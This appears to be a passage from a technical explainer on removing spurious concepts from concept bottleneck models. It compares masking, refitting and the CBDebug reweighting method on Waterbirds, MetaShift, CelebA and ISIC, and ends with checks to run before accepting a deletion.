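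Besides Waterbirds, they used a version of MetaShift in which the task is to tell cats from dogs and the misleading cue is whether the animal is indoors or outdoors. They trained each model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds. Six computer science graduate students then marked the concepts they considered spurious, with two students assigned to each trained model.

For PIP-Net, the students looked at the ten patches that activated each concept most strongly. On Waterbirds, the two students judging the same model agreed 97.9% of the time. For Post-hoc CBM, they read the concepts' names, and agreement was only 51.4%. If this figure counts matching yes-or-no decisions, random guessing would produce about the same agreement. Some names are hard to judge because textures such as "lacelike" and "porous" could describe either feathers or a background.

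The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with the standard deviation between runs:

| | Post-hoc CBM | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 25.8% ± 3.0 | 71.9% ± 2.7 |
| Masking | 13.9% ± 15.8 | 74.4% ± 2.2 |
| Ordinary retraining | 33.2% ± 6.4 | 72.5% ± 1.0 |
| CBDebug | 51.9% ± 16.2 | 79.4% ± 4.3 |

"Ordinary retraining" again means refitting for Post-hoc CBM and fine-tuning the whole network for PIP-Net, here for another 30 passes through the data.

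The pattern on MetaShift was similar, but the differences were smaller. Post-hoc CBM fell from 84.5% to 73.9% after masking, returned to 84.4% after refitting and reached 89.3% with CBDebug. PIP-Net started at 52.4% and scored 55.0% after masking, 53.3% after refitting and 57.3% with CBDebug.

### Why masking hurt one model and not the other

Enouen and Galhotra suggest that Post-hoc CBM did worse because it used so few concepts. When background concepts predict the answer well, a sparse layer leaves out many of the useful bird concepts, and masking doesn't restore them. PIP-Net could still use many other patches. But its gain of 2.5 points is no larger than the variation between runs, so masking may have had little effect on it.

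With few concepts, masking can also tilt a model towards one class. Suppose the waterbird total is 3 × "water" + 1 × "hooked beak", and the landbird total is 1 × "forest" + 2 × "olive crown". A gull on water scores 0.9 for "water", 0.8 for "hooked beak", 0.2 for "forest" and 0.5 for "olive crown". (The last score is too high for a gull, but CLIP often gives middling scores to absent features.)

| | Waterbird total | Landbird total |
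|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| "Water" and "forest" masked | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Masked, then rescaled | 3.2 | 1.5 |

Masking turns a right answer into a wrong one because the waterbird class loses three quarters of its weight and the landbird class loses only one third. Rescaling multiplies each class's remaining weights so that they add up to the old total. This gives "hooked beak" a weight of 4 and "olive crown" a weight of 3, which makes the answer right again.

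A later experiment on CelebA fits this explanation. The task was to tell blonde hair from dark hair, and masking cut Post-hoc CBM's average accuracy from 76.2% to 19.9%. With only two possible answers, accuracy that low suggests that the masked model classified nearly everyone as blonde, the rarer class.

Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, repeated the Waterbirds test with the same list of 533 concepts. They compared a sparse linear CBM with their own Hoeffding CBM, which gives each concept a curve instead of a single weight, and limited both to about ten concepts per class. Masking the background concepts in the Hoeffding CBM left it strongly biased towards "landbird". Accuracy on landbirds over water rose from 58.0% to 97.7%, but accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 89.3% to 36.1%, and accuracy on the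 worst group, waterbirds on land, fell from 34.9% to 11.7%.

The paper's figures for the masked linear CBM are harder to interpret. It reports 0% accuracy on both groups with a misleading background and 100% on the other two, and calls the result a trivial predictor. But a model that gave every image the same answer would get one kind of bird right on both backgrounds. To produce the reported figures, the model would have to follow the background perfectly, which is implausible after losing its background concepts. The table probably contains an error, since the overall score of 50% would also fit a model that always gave the same answer.

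### Earlier pruning tests and newer rivals

Researchers knew early on that rescaling the remaining weights after a deletion helps. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) tested deletion on ten MetaShift scenarios in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, the paper that introduced the model. In one scenario, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, but the test photographs of tables did not. They set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero, which is masking for one class only. Across the ten scenarios, this raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%. Rescaling the remaining weights as well raised it to 75.0%, tripling the gain without any training. Fine-tuning on images from the test setting reached 85.9%, but a practitioner may not have those images.

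A user study also tested whether people can pick the right concepts to prune without knowing what is wrong with the data. Thirty machine-learning practitioners and researchers each worked through nine scenarios. In each, they saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to prune. They took about 34 seconds and removed three or four concepts per scenario. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Pruning the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%, so the benefit came from people's choices, not just from having fewer concepts. An automated search that could see the test results did slightly better, reaching 74.0%.

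All 30 volunteers improved the model on average, but only eight improved it in every scenario. The test deliberately excluded images containing the shortcut, such as a table with a dog beside it, so it couldn't detect whether deletion made the model worse on images it used to handle well.

More recent results for plain masking are less encouraging. When Bénard and colleagues masked spurious concepts in six MetaShift scenarios, the linear CBM's average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 78.1%. In one scenario, most training photographs of beds contained cats. Masking "cat" cut the linear model's accuracy on beds from 78% to zero, while accuracy on the other four classes stayed the same or improved. The Hoeffding CBM lost only 5 points on beds. Masking may have hurt the linear model here, after helping in 2022, because the model was limited to about ten concepts per class and its remaining weights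 were not rescaled.

The same team masked concepts that were clearly irrelevant in models trained on CIFAR-10, such as "horse's foot" for frogs. Masking 13 of them lowered the linear model's accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%, and masking five in the Hoeffding CBM lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point. The masked concepts evidently carried useful information under the wrong labels, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show that the deleted concepts were labeled correctly.

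A newer model rescales automatically. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, combine CLIP's concept scores into eight groups using Choquet integrals, which are weighted averages with extra terms for pairs of concepts. The weights are never negative and always add up to one, so when someone deletes a concept, all the remaining weights in a group grow by the same factor. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

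| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 46.5% ± 2.9 | 23.9% ± 2.7 |
| Spurious concepts left out from the start | 60.3% ± 3.5 | 32.2% ± 1.5 |
| Spurious concepts masked after training | 68.3% ± 10.1 | 37.8% ± 12.0 |
| Group-DRO | 67.3% ± 9.5 | 47.2% ± 3.2 |

Group-DRO trains a model by concentrating on the group with the highest loss, but it requires a group label for every training image. Masking roughly matched it on Waterbirds and did worse on CelebA. The results after masking vary too much to show that masking beats leaving the concepts out, and Kazmierczak and colleagues treat the two as comparable. They also knew from the datasets' design which concepts were spurious. Still, this is good evidence that masking can work without retraining if the model rebalances its weights. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that rescaling, so the grouping of concepts may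 also have helped.

### How retraining brings the background back

Refitting corrects the imbalance between classes, but it uses the same biased images, in which the background predicts the bird 95% of the time. The students saw only the concepts that Post-hoc CBM was using, and several hundred others remained on the list with zero weight. The "water" and "bamboo" proxies described earlier came from these unused concepts. On MetaShift, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase" as a sign of being indoors.

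Someone repairing such a model should therefore read the whole list, or keep deleting and refitting until no new background concepts appear. PIP-Net has no fixed list to read, because its concepts can change during retraining. Retraining the whole network on the biased images erased most of the small gain from masking.

Keeping only bird concepts doesn't solve the problem. Bénard and colleagues retrained their models using only the bird-related concepts they had kept. The linear CBM's accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 22.1% to 35.2%, similar to the improvement Enouen and Galhotra found with refitting, but its accuracy on waterbirds over water was 77.3%. The dataset's creators chose the backgrounds, so the two groups contain the same kinds of birds, and most of this 42-point gap must come from the background. CLIP's scores for concepts such as "gull-like body" apparently depend on the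 background too.

As a control, the same team instead kept only the background concepts. The linear CBM's accuracy fell to 14.6% on waterbirds on land, and from 61.2% to 50.1% on landbirds over water. The choice of concepts therefore affected accuracy, even though concepts with good names didn't guarantee good scores.

### How CBDebug works

CBDebug changes the training data so that the background is less useful for predicting the class. It has four steps:

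1. Score every training image for the deleted concepts, using the original concept predictor. A waterbird on grass gets a high score for "grass" and a low one for "beach". These scores stand in for background labels that nobody collected.
2. Give each image a weight, so that the deleted concepts' scores predict the class less well in the weighted data.
3. Alter some of the images that have low weights by adding pictures of deleted concepts, and keep their class labels.
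4. Retrain on the altered images with these weights. For Post-hoc CBM this means training only the linear layer.

The weights come from a technique called permutation weighting. The program makes a copy of the data and shuffles the class labels, which breaks any link between the deleted concepts' scores and the class. It then trains a classifier to tell real pairs of scores and labels from shuffled ones. If the classifier gives an image a probability η of coming from the shuffled data, the image's weight is

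u = η / (1 − η).

Suppose the scores revealed the background perfectly. Shuffling the Waterbirds labels would produce about 825 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the real data. The classifier should then give such a pair a probability of 825 / (825 + 56) = 0.936, and the weight works out as 825 / 56 = 14.7. The same calculation for the other groups gives the weights that would remove the link completely. They can be compared with the average weights that Enouen and Galhotra report for one student's choices:

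| Group | Weight that removes the link | Average weight in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The actual weights only partly correct the imbalance in backgrounds. In the original data, 95% of landbirds and 5% of waterbirds are on land. After weighting, the shares are about 88% and 39%, while a complete correction would make both 74%. The background still predicts the class, so the model can still gain by using it. The correction is probably incomplete because the deleted concepts' scores measure the background too imprecisely.

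Large weights also make training depend heavily on 56 photographs. The third step reduces this dependence by creating more images with unusual combinations. The program subtracts each image's weight from the largest weight, rescales the results to run from 0 to 1, and squares them to get the probability of altering each image. It is therefore most likely to alter typical images, such as waterbirds on water.

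For Post-hoc CBM, the program blends 75% of the original image with 25% of a generated picture of a deleted concept. A waterbird on water might gain some bamboo but keep the label "waterbird". For PIP-Net, the program pastes in patches that strongly activate the deleted concepts. It picks the concepts at random, so a waterbird on water can also gain more beach. The alterations weaken the usual pairing of bird and background but don't systematically reverse it.

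On PIP-Net, CBDebug's 79.4% was also higher than the results of two other methods for reducing bias. ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that penalises the network for responding to patches people have rejected, reached 71.6%, which is no improvement on the original model. Learning from Failure, which uses no human feedback and gives more weight to examples that are hard for a deliberately biased model, reached 75.4%. With the students' feedback, CBDebug therefore scored about four points higher than the best automatic method in the comparison.

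After CBDebug, the top five concepts for waterbirds in Post-hoc CBM no longer included any backgrounds, and were instead "duck-like body", "hooked seabird beak", "orange wings", "orange eyes" and "orange nape". These look better than "water", but few waterbirds have orange wings, so it isn't clear what those scores measure. On CelebA, the top concepts for dark hair after CBDebug included "granite", "mirror" and "house".

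### A language model as the judge

Enouen and Halhotra also replaced the students with GPT-3.5-turbo, by then an old language model. They used it to classify each concept in Post-hoc CBM as spurious or not from its name, and it marked more concepts as spurious than the students had. This made it easy to add two datasets. In CelebA, gender was the misleading cue for hair colour. In ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion images, the task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, and the misleading cues included rulers, ink marks and gel bubbles.

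ISIC has seven such cues, which make 128 possible combinations. That is too many for worst-group accuracy to be useful, so the table gives AUC for ISIC and worst-group accuracy for the other datasets.

| | Waterbirds | MetaShift | CelebA | ISIC (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 25.8% | 84.5% | 8.7% | 0.393 |
| Masking | 2.5% | 79.6% | 6.5% | 0.417 |
| Refitting | 38.0% | 83.0% | 22.2% | 0.377 |
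| Reweighting without altered images | 61.9% | 84.1% | 53.3% | 0.526 |
| CBDebug | 58.3% | 87.5% | 51.3% | 0.580 |

CBDebug beat refitting on all four datasets, but reweighting alone did slightly better than the full method on Waterbirds and CelebA. In the students' Waterbirds sessions with Post-hoc CBM, reweighting alone reached 55.6%, compared with 51.9% for the full method. These differences are smaller than the standard deviations, so they don't show that altering images is harmful. Still, a team using Post-hoc CBM could reasonably try reweighting first, since it is simpler. PIP-Net benefited more from the altered images, which raised its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.2% with reweighting alone to 79.4%.

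On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by more than 42 points, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Whether this makes the model better depends on how common each group will be where the model is used and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

The ISIC results are poor for every method. The original model's AUC was 0.393, where guessing would give 0.5, so it ranked the benign lesion above the malignant one in about 61% of pairs. A model does consistently worse than chance when it relies on cues that predict the wrong label in the test data, and these test splits were designed to expose reliance on the misleading cues. Masking and refitting left the model below chance. Altering images without reweighting lowered the AUC to 0.186, perhaps because generated pictures don't blend naturally into medical images. CBDebug scored 0.580, with a standard deviation of 0.116 over three runs,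 so it isn't clearly better than guessing.

Most of the Post-hoc CBM results vary widely. Disagreement between the students could be one cause, since the standard deviation of CBDebug on Waterbirds was 16.2 points with student feedback and 6.0 with the language model's. But the standard deviation for reweighting alone was about 15 points with either source of feedback. Enouen and Galhotra attribute the variation mainly to random differences in initialisation and training.

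### What carries over to models trained on human labels

PIP-Net and Post-hoc CBM have no table of human concept labels, so these experiments test deletion from a model rather than from a label table. The lesson about masking should carry over to any CBM with a linear task predictor and a short concept list, such as the ten concepts for the OAI knee x-rays. The risk that retraining on biased images will restore the shortcut should carry over too, because the shortcut comes from the images and task labels. The sizes of the gains are much less likely to transfer.

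Human-labelled concept lists often contain no spurious concept to delete. For example, CUB's 112 concepts all describe birds. Enouen and Galhotra argue that models using such lists can still learn shortcuts, which are then concealed in other concepts' scores, whereas models that discover their own concepts make the shortcuts visible. CBDebug would have nothing to score in its first step unless a person or a VLM labelled the backgrounds.

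If the table contains a "beach" column, its labels could replace the estimated scores, which should make the weights more accurate. But even when bird class and background are balanced, the concept predictor g can still learn to detect webbed feet partly from sand. To prevent this, the weights would also have to break the link between "beach" and the other concept labels, and be applied when training g as well as the task predictor. None of these studies tested this approach.

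If a concept was deleted because its labels were wrong, the test should separate images that the old labels described correctly from those they described wrongly, instead of separating birds by background. For "black underparts" in CUB, that would mean testing black terns with white underparts separately from the others.

### Checks before accepting a deletion

These checks need a set of test images that nobody used when choosing which concepts to delete.

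1. **Measure accuracy in every subgroup.** Compare each group before and after the deletion, including the groups where the deleted concept used to help. When Bénard and colleagues retrained the linear CBM on bird concepts, its worst group gained 13 points, but accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 88.3% to 77.3%. With 50 images in a group and an accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin is about 14 points either way, so the rare combinations may need more photographs.

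2. **Count the changed predictions.** List how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong, separately for each group. In the masked Hoeffding CBM, overall accuracy fell by only 9 points, although one group gained 40 points and another lost 53. Compare the total with how often two unedited models that differ only in random seed disagree. After a successful deletion, most of the additional changes should be corrections to images where the deleted concept was misleading.

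3. **Search for proxies among the kept concepts.** Read every concept that now has weight, especially any that had none before. Then train a simple classifier to predict the deleted concept from the scores of the kept ones. If it can still detect "beach", the information is available to the task predictor, though the task predictor may not be using it. Pasting the same bird onto several backgrounds tests this directly, because the predicted species should stay the same.

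4. **Correct some concepts by hand.** Supply true values for one group of related concepts at a time, such as all the beak shapes. Accuracy should rise as more groups are corrected, as it did for the models in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026). A control is useful here. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* raises the scores of concepts that are present in an image, then repeats the test with shuffled concept labels, which keeps the number of edits the same but makes them meaningless. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) changes randomly chosen active concepts and finds almost no effect on the prediction. If true values lower accuracy, as Skirzyński and colleagues sometimes found with automated concept lists, the scores probably carry other information. If they change nothing, the model may never have learned the concept. In one type of model in that study, the internal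 codes for "present" and "absent" were nearly identical for concepts that the model couldn't recognise.

5. **Repeat everything with several random seeds.** With a standard deviation of 16 points, as in the CBDebug sessions on Post-hoc CBM, even an average of six independent runs is uncertain by about 17 points either way. A single good run is therefore very weak evidence. For each seed, also delete the same number of randomly chosen concepts, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did. The chosen deletion should beat the random one by clearly more than the results vary between seeds.
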